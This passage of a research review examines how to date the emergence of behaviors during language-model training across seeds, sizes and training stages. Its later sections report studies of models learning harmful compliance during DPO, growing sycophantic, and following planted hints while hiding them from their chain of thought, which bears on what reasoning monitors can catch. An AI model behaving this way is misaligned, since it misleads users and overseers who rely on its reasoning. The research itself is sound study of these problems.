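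However, a shift adapter can still store new facts. Adapters trained on tables of arbitrary pairs could hold about 200 entries. Testing on unseen items helps distinguish storing new facts from drawing out a behavior the model already had. In another experiment, the model had to learn an arbitrary word for each letter of the alphabet from examples covering only 8 of the 26 letters. The shift adapter correctly answered 28% of the questions about those 8 letters and 0.1% of those about the others, while LoRA answered 48% and 0%. On behaviors the models could already produce, such as copying the input, most of the adapters' gains carried over to new examples.

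Writing systems are the hardest case to interpret. The team trained OLMo 2 7B to produce text in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA succeeded with 40 to 42 of the scripts, but the shift adapter succeeded with only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter succeeded with 38 to 41. The LoRA results therefore date the behavior to 9 billion tokens or earlier, while the shift adapter results date it to between 9 and 105 billion.

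Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model had not yet formed the capacity at 9 billion tokens, and that LoRA did not simply uncover a hidden one. Their evidence comes from keeping only the part of the trained LoRA's adjustment that is the same for every input. This part alone produced none of the scripts at 9 billion tokens and 37 to 40 of them at 105 billion.

That shows LoRA worked differently at the two checkpoints, but the conclusion also depends on their definition, under which a capacity is present only if the same adjustment on every input can bring it out. A model could have most of what it needs to write Thai and still require adjustments that vary with the input. One way to measure how much the model learns from LoRA itself is to give the untrained network the same training, as He and colleagues did with their probes. If LoRA succeeds there too, its success at 9 billion tokens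 is no evidence that pretraining contributed anything.

### What each method dates

The methods give different dates because they test for different things.

| Method | What the first success dates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | When the model shows the behavior without help | The date is late if the model misunderstands the format |
| Readout from another checkpoint | When the hidden state gives the right answer through a readout from a different point in training | Success can depend on how the two sets of coordinates line up |
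| Linear probe | When a simple classifier can read the relevant information from the hidden state | The model may not use the information, and an untrained network may pass |
| Shift adapter | When a constant adjustment is enough to produce the behavior | The adapter can store a few hundred items |
| LoRA | When the model can produce the behavior after limited training | The training may teach the behavior |

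An auditor should choose the method that fits the concern. The date from plain prompts is relevant to when ordinary users could first have seen a behavior. If the weights are public and anyone can fine-tune them, the LoRA date matters more. It then makes little difference whether LoRA revealed the behavior or taught it, because an attacker gets the same result.

An auditor investigating which training data caused a behavior needs both dates. In the example with a threshold of 0.60, the data that gave the model the underlying ability probably came before 449 billion tokens. Whatever made the ability show up in response to plain prompts may have come at any point in the next 3.4 trillion tokens. An auditor with only the later date might search the batches just before it and miss the data that mattered most.

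## 2025–2026: whether the date repeats across seeds, sizes and model families

Searching the batches before an onset assumes that those batches contributed to it. A developer can test this assumption by training the model again with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. If the behavior begins at about the same step even though the model has read different text by then, no particular batch caused it. If it begins much later, or never, the first date applies only to the first run, and the cause may lie in the data order or the starting weights.

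An auditor of a large model can seldom check whether a date repeats across seeds, because each repeat takes as much compute as the original run. Compute also limits research on far smaller models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from training on artificial sequences before it sees any text. Its main experiments are single runs for lack of compute, but the team trained two more seeds as a check. The baseline's average score on downstream tasks barely changed across the three seeds (54.3, 54.0 and 54.5). On one grammar benchmark, however, the baseline varied by 1.6 points, and the effect of the artificial sequences ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

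### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues built the PolyPythias to measure this kind of variation. They trained the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters nine more times each, for ten runs per size. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so comparing the runs cannot show which one changed a date. The team did not go above 410 million parameters because of compute costs. They mention a set of ten 7B models trained on 210 billion tokens each, but its developers have not published the checkpoints.

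Average scores followed much the same path in nearly all the runs. Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks began to rise around step 1,000. Probes for linguistic information, such as parts of speech, improved quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then mostly leveled off. The team divided training into an initial learning phase, from step 1,000 to 10,000, and a "critical" phase, from step 10,000 to 100,000. A heading in their discussion places most of the improvement in the critical phase, but the text beneath it places most of the learning between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

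These dates are accurate only to the nearest power of ten. The initial phase alone runs from 2.1 to 21 billion tokens. The team scored no checkpoints on the multiple-choice tasks between steps 3,000 and 13,000, and the boundary at step 10,000 falls in that gap. If accuracy jumped at step 4,000 in one run and at step 12,000 in another, their graphs could look identical.

Some unwanted behavior appeared even earlier. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to match pronouns to the right gender and, at about the same time, developed a strong preference for male words. Scores on the bias benchmarks varied widely between seeds. The team attributes this variation to unreliable benchmarks and doubts that the runs differed so much in bias.

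### Agreement on individual answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy and still answer different questions correctly. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0, question by question, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which the two runs agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On questions with four options that the models choose equally often, p_e is 25%. A kappa of 0.7 then means that two runs give the same answer to 77.5% of the questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means 62.5%.

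Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 around step 10,000 and stayed there. The team suspects that the untrained models all settle on the same wrong answers at first, so the early peak is probably not a sign of shared learning. By the end of training, two runs of the same model still disagreed on more than a third of such questions.

Auditors often care about a single question, such as whether a model will give working instructions for one particular attack. The date when a model reaches a given average score on a broad benchmark should be fairly similar across training runs, but the date when it starts giving a particular answer may not be.

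### Outliers and phases in the weights

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, had spikes in their training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. They were also the only runs to finish more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Anyone who had trained only seed 4 would have dated several losses of ability that did not occur in the other eight 410M runs.

The team also looked for phases in the weights. They calculated summary statistics for every checkpoint, such as the variance of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, which shows when a run changes state. In stable runs, the states occurred in a fixed order. The table gives the average step of each transition and its spread across seeds.

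| Model size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without the two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

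In the four smaller sizes, changing the seed moved a transition by a few thousand steps at most, while changing the size moved the second transition by up to 24,000. In the 410M model, the first three transitions vary by more than 20,000 steps even among the eight normal runs, and the team does not explain why. The table therefore gives an auditor no reason to assume that runs become more alike as models grow. The states describe the weights, and the team did not link them to particular behaviors.

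### One skill, ten dates

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same fifty runs to date individual skills. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat and has to supply the next one. If the final model's top choice was right, they searched for the first checkpoint that also got it right. They used a binary search, which takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. This assumes that a model never loses a skill, which they say they checked. They dated the onset to the midpoint between the first correct checkpoint and the one before it, so after step 1,000 the date is off by at most 500 steps.

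All ten 160M runs and all ten 410M runs learned the repetition task, but at different points in training. Some smaller models never learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The same pattern held for three other tasks, including indirect object identification. Because the search starts from models that succeed at the end of training, it would count a run that gained a skill and later lost it as never having had it.

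The scatter is unlikely to come from the scoring, because the probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. The team took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model seems to have lacked little except the right attention patterns.

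Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one soon. In the simplest version, every head has the same small chance of finding the pattern at each step. Doubling the number of heads would then halve both the average wait and the spread between seeds. The spread would still be as large as the wait, so the date from one run would be a poor predictor of the date in another. The experiments cover only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion weights, and whether harder skills behave this way is an open question.

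These results fit with the smooth, repeatable averages in the PolyPythias. If each question has its own partly random onset, an average over hundreds of questions rises at nearly the same rate in every run, even though the dates for individual questions differ.

Whether a skill appears at all can also depend on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on some tasks are bimodal across seeds, with runs falling into two clusters and few in between. Making the model larger gradually changes the share of runs in the better cluster, but a researcher with one run at each size can mistake this for a sudden breakthrough. The pattern also appeared with continuous loss measures.

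### Phases shared across architectures

Some broad features of training repeat across model sizes and training corpora as well as seeds. Michaelov and colleagues tested how well three simple quantities predict the probability a model gives a word: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability (how often it follows the previous four words in the training corpus), and its similarity in meaning to the context. They fitted a regression at each of about 1,400 checkpoints, from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights trained on two corpora.

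Every model went through the same three phases. In the first, its predictions came to depend heavily on word frequency and began to depend on a word's similarity to the context. In the second, the influence of word frequency fell and that of 5-gram probability rose. In the third, both influences changed more slowly. When the influence of word frequency peaked, frequency, similarity to the context and 5-gram probability together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's word probabilities.

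The Parc suite includes a transformer (the standard design, which Pythia uses), a state-space model called Mamba and a recurrent network called RWKV, each trained with six seeds on the same sequences in the same order. From step 80 onward, their word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures. The Mamba and RWKV models are small, though, and their runs are short.

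The timing of the phases was less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, but in the Stanford GPT-2 runs the larger size entered them later. Models trained on the GPT-2 corpus generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, and each of their steps uses only a quarter as many tokens, so counting in tokens widens the gap. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to induction heads would give the opposite order, with about 780 steps for the GPT-2 settings and 390 for Pythia's. The corpora also differ, but a timing rule for one behavior evidently can't be assumed to work for another.

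Michaelov and colleagues think next-word prediction itself may force models through these phases, whatever their design. That would explain why the sequence is stable, but also make it less useful to an auditor, because a phase that every model passes through reveals little about what one model learned from its own data.

### The Implicit Curriculum study

Liu and colleagues asked whether specific skills also appear in a fixed order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, they ranked the tasks by the date at which exact-match accuracy passed 80%, and they compared the models in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation:

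ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's positions in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The mean over 45 pairs was 0.81, and the pairs ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (The text names nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and the main comparison does list a tenth, Pythia 2.8B.) Copying came first, followed by simple string operations, word forms, translation and then harder reasoning.

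An appendix repeats the comparison on 36 pairs with other definitions of onset.

| Onset is the first checkpoint with | Mean ρ | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| Accuracy above 80%, sustained for three checkpoints | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

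Liu and colleagues explain the drop for relative thresholds by noting that a weak model can reach half of its own poor best score early without being able to do the task. Another explanation is that absolute thresholds put failed tasks together at the end of each ranking, so two models that fail the same tasks agree on that part. If two models both fail the same 40 of 100 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders, the rank correlation over all 100 is still about 0.77. With 20 shared failures it is about 0.48. Relative thresholds largely remove this group of failed tasks, since almost every model reaches half of its own best score at some point.

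Both models in the study usually scored zero throughout training on composite tasks that involve spelling a word backward. Calculating the correlation only over tasks that both models pass would show how much of the 0.81 reflects a common order of learning and how much reflects common limits.

### Composite skills that come before their parts

If models build complex skills out of simple ones, a composite task should emerge no earlier than its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. The composite emerged before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in the other three.

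All three stronger inversions involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree"), whereas the composite versions use a single word. Models may have learned the composite versions first because the input was easier to handle, in which case the inversions result from how the tests were designed.

The 54 cases in the expected order are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the composite right only 72% of the time under exact match. The composite would therefore pass 80% later than its parts even if the model learned both steps at the same time. A tie also counts as the expected order, and wide checkpoint spacing produces many ties. Liu and colleagues state a spacing of 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens are about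 50 billion apart. At that spacing, two skills that begin 40 billion tokens apart, more than an eighth of Pythia's run, can easily get the same date.

The team also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks from those of other tasks. For each task, they averaged the model's internal states over prompts that it answered correctly. They estimated the curve of a held-out composite from the curves of tasks with similar averages. The predicted and actual curves matched well in shape, with a mean R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy rose to between 19 and 32 percentage points, which is enough to greatly shift the estimated date at which accuracy reaches 80%. The method needs correct answers, so it can reconstruct the history of a skill that a model already has but can't predict one that has not yet appeared.

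### A stable order and a stable date

*Logic Before Language* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that skill acquisition is broadly consistent across seeds, model families and training mixtures. But Liu and colleagues compared different models and did not retrain any of them with new seeds. They also measured only the order in which skills were acquired, which can stay the same even if every date changes.

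Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small transformers on eight algorithmic tasks at once and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps. He counted a task as learned when accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. The table gives the step at which this happened for three of the six model sizes, at medium difficulty.

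| Task | 0.4M weights | 7.4M weights | 151M weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Copy | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Reverse | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Parity (odd or even number of ones) | 900 | 3,700 | 900 |
| Sort | 1,100 | 900 | 500 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| Remainder after division | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,400 |

The smallest and largest models learned the tasks in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.95), but the largest learned the three hardest tasks in about half the steps. Predicting the largest model's timing from the smallest's would place multiplication 3,500 steps too late. The models differed in learning rate as well as size, with the three largest trained at a third of the smaller ones' peak rate.

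Even the order is reliable only for tasks of clearly different difficulty. Multiplication and remainders swap places in two of the three columns, and parity's position also varies. Baherwani and colleagues found similar variation in a more controlled experiment. They trained a one-layer network to produce 16 outputs, each depending on three of 16 input bits, so that all the outputs were equally hard. The network learned them one at a time in sudden jumps, in an order that varied with the seed. A broad sequence such as copying before translation can therefore hold across models, but two behaviors of similar difficulty may not keep their order from one run to the next.

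### What a small model's schedule can predict

A developer could cheaply train several small copies of a planned model and save checkpoints often. These runs should give a fair picture of the general course of training. Tigges and colleagues found that the same kinds of attention head appear at similar token counts over a wide range of model sizes. In the PolyPythias, the probes' learning curves had an average correlation of 0.99 across model sizes. But curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly even if one starts thousands of steps after another, so this correlation doesn't show that the dates match.

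Small models may also help to identify a bad run, though only late. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted their five-state method to the 31M, 70M or 160M models, applied it to the 410M runs and used the time spent in each state to predict each run's final accuracy. The R² was at least 0.96, but with only ten runs and five states whose counts always add up to the same total, random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.44. Most of the rest probably comes from separating the two outliers from the other eight runs. States fitted to the 14M model predicted accuracy poorly, with an R² of 0.18. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction, by which time a developer has already paid for most of the run.

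Billa proposes using small models as a guide to a different signal, the number of dimensions a model effectively uses to represent a task's prompts. Early in training this number collapses and then recovers, and for hard tasks the collapse comes before the model can do the task. The pattern looks much the same in Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights. But on every benchmark he tested, the number was lowest between steps 32 and 256, so the collapse would precede any skill learned later and can't show when the model learned it.

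The collapse also doesn't mean that a model will later acquire the skill. On a set of logical deduction puzzles, Pythia 2.8B scored 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. The 410M model went through the same collapse at step 32, but its score peaked at 28% around step 100,000 and then fell to 4%. With a threshold of 40%, the larger model has an onset between steps 50,000 and 143,000, and the smaller model has no onset.

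## 2025–2026: dating harmful and unwanted behaviors that arise after pretraining

Grammar, copying and arithmetic begin in pretraining, but a base model only continues text and has no consistent way of responding to a user. Post-training largely determines whether the model refuses dangerous requests, flatters users or explains its reasoning honestly, so many of the behaviors that worry auditors appear there. Post-training stages also take far fewer steps. The first stage of OLMo 3's pretraining took about 1.4 million steps, whereas an RL run discussed below took 2,400 and a fine-tuning experiment took only 40. A developer who saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as is common in pretraining, would save two during that RL run and none during the fine-tuning.

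### What each stage trains on

SFT works much like pretraining, but on examples the developer has chosen, often from the output of stronger models. OLMo 3's RL stage relies heavily on verifiable rewards, which a program can assign by, for instance, checking whether a math answer is right.

For each pair of answers to the same prompt, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ (log π(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁺)) − (log π(y⁻) − log π₀(y⁻)) ] ),

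where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage. β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If both answers flatter the user and the preferred one flatters slightly more, training can still push the model toward flattery.

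Developers often build preference pairs automatically. For OLMo 2, Ai2 sampled answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. When the grader mistakenly scores a harmful answer above a refusal, the resulting pair trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found an unwanted behavior learned in training without knowing in advance what to look for. They compared OLMo 2 7B after SFT with the same model after DPO. For each prompt that the two checkpoints answered differently, they ran both answers through the SFT model and subtracted the average internal state for the SFT answer from the average for the DPO answer. They did the same for a sample of DPO training pairs, subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one. They then grouped prompts with training pairs whose differences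 had similar directions.

Some groups were harmless. After DPO, the model used about six times as many bold markers and gave longer replies to greetings. Another group contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused but the DPO model sometimes answered. The trigger was a harmless instruction at the end of the request. In Xiao and Aranguri's example, a request for something harmful to yell at one's parents, the SFT model refused with or without the words "no more than 50 words", but the DPO model sometimes complied when those words were present.

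The researchers then tested 120 prompts of this kind, sampling 100 answers to each. The rate of harmful answers was near zero after SFT and 7.63% after DPO. In the 32B model, it reached 25% after DPO. Most safety tests use a harmful request on its own, so they would probably have missed the behavior.

The two stage checkpoints place the onset during the DPO stage. Xiao and Aranguri also tested checkpoints saved during the stage, using only ten prompts, and saw the harmful rate rise gradually. The slow rise fits the cause they found. The most closely matching training pairs were harmful requests where the grader had preferred a compliant answer, such as a medieval-style insult aimed at a named person, over a refusal. If such pairs are scattered through the stage, the batches just before the harmful rate crosses any threshold are not unusual.

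### Testing the cause by retraining

To test whether these pairs caused it, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs by how well they matched the behavior, changed the data, and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the DPO data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs at random | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap the preference in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
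| Swap the preference in the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |
| Remove all pairs involving the four most over-represented source models | 2.33% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the rate by 63%, while removing random pairs had little effect, so the ranking found much of the cause. Swapping the top-ranked pairs cut the rate by 78%, but swapping random pairs also cut it by 35%. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out variation between training runs. Three runs with different numbers of randomly removed pairs gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%, which suggests that this variation is smaller than the main effect.

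Skipping DPO would also have prevented the behavior, but the model's score on a math benchmark rose from 53.8% to 72.5% during DPO. Removing the top-ranked pairs kept that gain.

The method also found a group of harmful role-play requests in OLMo 3 7B. Xiao and Aranguri ran these prompts 50 times through each checkpoint, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO. They describe the model as susceptible only after DPO, but the 39.3% rate after SFT contradicts this. The onset falls in the DPO stage if the threshold is a 50% rate of harmful answers, and in SFT or earlier if it is 20%. The rise is probably smaller for role-play requests in general, because the method selected this group partly because its behavior changed between the two checkpoints.

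### Sycophancy and its conflicting dates

Researchers disagree more about the origin of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Many attribute it to preference training, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scoring three model families at every released stage on three benchmarks. The table gives the results for OLMo 3 7B, where a higher percentage means more sycophancy.

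| Test | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user argues against it | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

In all three model families and on all three tests, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are mainly responsible.

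The 92% figure compares levels, however, which include whatever the model had before the stage began. By the same calculation, the OLMo 3 base model's score was already 88% of the DPO model's on the opinion test and 123% on the test with counterarguments. The change at each stage is more informative for dating. On the advice test, SFT accounts for 31.0 of the 33.9 points gained between the base model and the final one. On the opinion test, SFT added 8.0 points, DPO 2.2 and RL 11.7. More than half of the rise on the opinion test therefore came from RL, which rewards mostly checkable answers. This is unexpected given both the usual explanation and the paper's title.

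Yang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. They found a direction in each finished model's internal state that corresponds to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about equally on average in two of the three model families, but there was much more SFT data, and it included the four highest-scoring datasets in every family. They describe this evidence as suggestive because a dataset can activate a direction without having created it.

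*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B more than doubles during DPO and stays high through RL. Yang and colleagues, who also tested the 7B size, found that DPO never raised an OLMo 3 score by more than 4.0 points. Both teams compared public stage checkpoints, so most of the disagreement about dating probably comes from the tests.

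The researchers also split the DPO stage's data. One part has 125,000 pairs made by delta learning, in which a strong model (Qwen3-32B) writes the preferred answer and a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B) writes the rejected answer. Another has 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged. Training the SFT model only on the delta-learning pairs produced a higher rate of sycophantic agreement than training it only on the judged pairs. This narrows the behavior's origin from the whole stage to part of its data, which comparing the released checkpoints could not have done.

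It may not be possible to trace OLMo 3's sycophancy to particular DPO pairs. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers had a language model label the preferred and rejected answers in the DPO data as sycophantic or not, and found no clear signal. They also removed 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe, which reduced the behavior only slightly compared with their baselines. Removing the same number of pairs had cut harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by more than half. One explanation is that delta learning teaches the model the difference between a strong and a weak writer, and this difference includes a tendency to agree even where no single answer looks sycophantic. If so, many pairs each contribute a little to the sycophancy, and an auditor could not identify them by reading the data.

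### Separating influence from firmness

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that two things have been mixed together in these studies. A model changes its answer when a user's suggestion outweighs the model's own confidence, so the rate of changed answers depends on both. They measured the two separately on multiple-choice questions:

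lead = log p(the model's own answer) − log p(the answer the user suggests),

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it.

Suppose a base model's answer starts with a lead of 1.0 over the user's answer, its post-trained version's answer starts with a lead of 3.0, and the user's suggestion reduces both leads by 1.5. Only the base model switches to the user's answer. A researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had reduced sycophancy, although the suggestion moved both models by the same amount.

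The team tested 13 checkpoints from five families, including OLMo 2 7B at four stages, on four sets of questions. When the claim came before the question, every base model already responded to it and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Post-training changed the strength of these effects and made the models firmer, but did not change how they ranked the sources. When the researchers instead sent a bare objection after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, at every level of firmness.

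Two forms of sycophancy begin at different times. Deference to a claim in the prompt begins in pretraining, while giving in to a bare objection begins in post-training. The second finding seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' result that a base model gave up correct answers 78.4% of the time. However, their test used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, and base models may follow an argument while ignoring a bare objection. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* supports the early date for at least part of the behavior. It reports an internal direction for sycophancy that formed very early in OLMo 3's pretraining and carried over to the post-trained model.

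### Following a hint and hiding it

Some OLMo 3 models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning can help auditors detect bad intent only if it reflects what drove the answer. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, planted a wrong answer in metadata around each question. They checked whether OLMo 3 32B adopted it and whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint when it did. They used 100 questions that the model could answer at every stage and sampled 20 answers to each.

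| Stage | Follows the hint | Hides it, among answers that follow | Follows and hides, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 78% | 9% |
| After SFT | 19% | 43% | 8% |
| After DPO | 15% | 57% | 9% |
| After RL | 10% | 51% | 5% |

Dhoot and colleagues found that the model began following planted hints after SFT and concealed this more often after DPO. After SFT, it often worked out the right answer, then wrote that it would go with the different answer in the metadata. After DPO, it more often constructed an argument that led to the planted answer. The change from DPO to RL was not statistically significant.

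The last column multiplies the rate at which the model follows the hint by the rate at which it conceals doing so. The product is approximate because the paper adjusts concealment for chance. It barely changes between SFT and DPO because DPO made the model less likely to follow the hint but more likely to hide it when it did. An auditor can use the product to estimate how often a reader of the reasoning would be misled, and by that measure DPO does not mark an onset. The concealment rate is more useful for judging whether a monitor would catch an answer that follows a hint.

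Whether an answer counts as hiding the hint also depends on how its wording is judged. After RL, 76% of the answers counted as hiding the hint still named the planted metadata somewhere in the reasoning, up from 48% after SFT. A monitor that flagged any mention of the metadata would have caught most of these post-RL answers.

Dhoot and colleagues caution against taking the base model's 78% as evidence that concealment began before post-training. The base model often repeated the planted letter with no reasoning, or gave the answer first and added reasoning afterward, so there was nothing to conceal. It also doesn't follow chat instructions, and it gave a usable answer on only about 55% of attempts until the team presented the question as part of a document of worked solutions. The claim that SFT creates hint following also needs care, because when the researchers made the models answer immediately,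 the base model already followed the hint 11 percentage points more often than chance, compared with 30 points after SFT.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests honesty differently, by measuring how much a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision on a similar case. If the observer is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it, the explanation closes a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction. In contrast to the previous finding, results on OLMo 3's checkpoints suggest that explanations may become more faithful throughout post-training. Both findings can be true because explaining an ordinary decision and admitting to using a planted hint are different tasks, so "honest reasoning" has no single acquisition date.

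### An RL run where recall falls

The studies so far mostly compare checkpoints from the ends of training stages. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a series of checkpoints from a single RL run, in which Ai2 trained the OLMo 3 7B base model directly on coding rewards. They gave the model a list of pairs such as "mutex: queue", followed by distracting text, and then asked for the item paired with one of the names. A coding assistant needs this ability to keep track of which instruction applies to which file.

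Five saved checkpoints cover the 2,400-step run. With ten pairs to remember, the model's recall fell from 59% to 51% over the run, while the accuracy of a probe that read the right answer from the model's internal state showed no trend. The model may have kept the information but used it less well, though the evidence for this is weak. Each score is based on 300 trials, so the fall in recall is only about twice its standard error. With five checkpoints, the usual rank test can reach the 5% significance level only if the probe's accuracy falls from each checkpoint to the next, so a real but uneven decline would count as "no trend".

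Another analysis in the same paper does find a decline. During RL on coding rewards, a probe fitted to the base model and left unchanged fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, and probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from 86% to 79%. The reported p-value for the unchanged probe is 0.0004, which is possible with seven checkpoints but not with five, so this analysis must use a different set of checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that a missing trend does not prove that the information survived. The gap between the two kinds of probe also matters to auditors, because a probe fitted once and reused on later checkpoints can lose accuracy when the model has only changed how it stores an ability, not lost it.

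On the same kind of test, OLMo 2 7B improved most during SFT, when its recall errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. Errors then fell only to 49 after DPO and 48 in the final model.

### What a comparison of stages can date

Comparing the final checkpoints of two consecutive training stages can show that a behavior began during the second stage, but not at which step. In OLMo 2, such a comparison shows that harmful compliance began during DPO. It can't show which part of the stage was responsible, because the data, training objective, learning rate and starting weights usually all change at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha make the same point about their own stage comparisons, which they call observational.

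Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that a training stage's name can be misleading. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Ai2 trained two versions through the same sequence of stages on different data. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two teacher models, and the Instruct version from a wider mixture of sources. A third group of models, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

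| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of the loss in the Think models occurs during SFT, while a large share of the loss in the Instruct models occurs during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data, since the stages are the same and the data differ. A researcher who studied only the Think models might instead blame SFT as a method. DPO also had little left to remove from the Think model after SFT.

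Ai2 began the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. The Think SFT checkpoint had lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and the Instruct model's SFT on broader data then restored part of it. Comparing only the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint would show a 38% loss, but not the larger loss and partial recovery that produced it. An auditor therefore needs to know which checkpoint each stage started from before using the sequence to date a change.

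Comparisons between the base model and the SFT model are especially unreliable because the test often has to change. Yang and colleagues replaced the chat format with a plain question-and-answer prompt when they ran the advice test on base models, and Dhoot and colleagues had to build a special prompt. A behavior may seem to begin at SFT only because the test did not work properly on the base model. Comparisons of elicitation methods in pretraining had already shown this problem.

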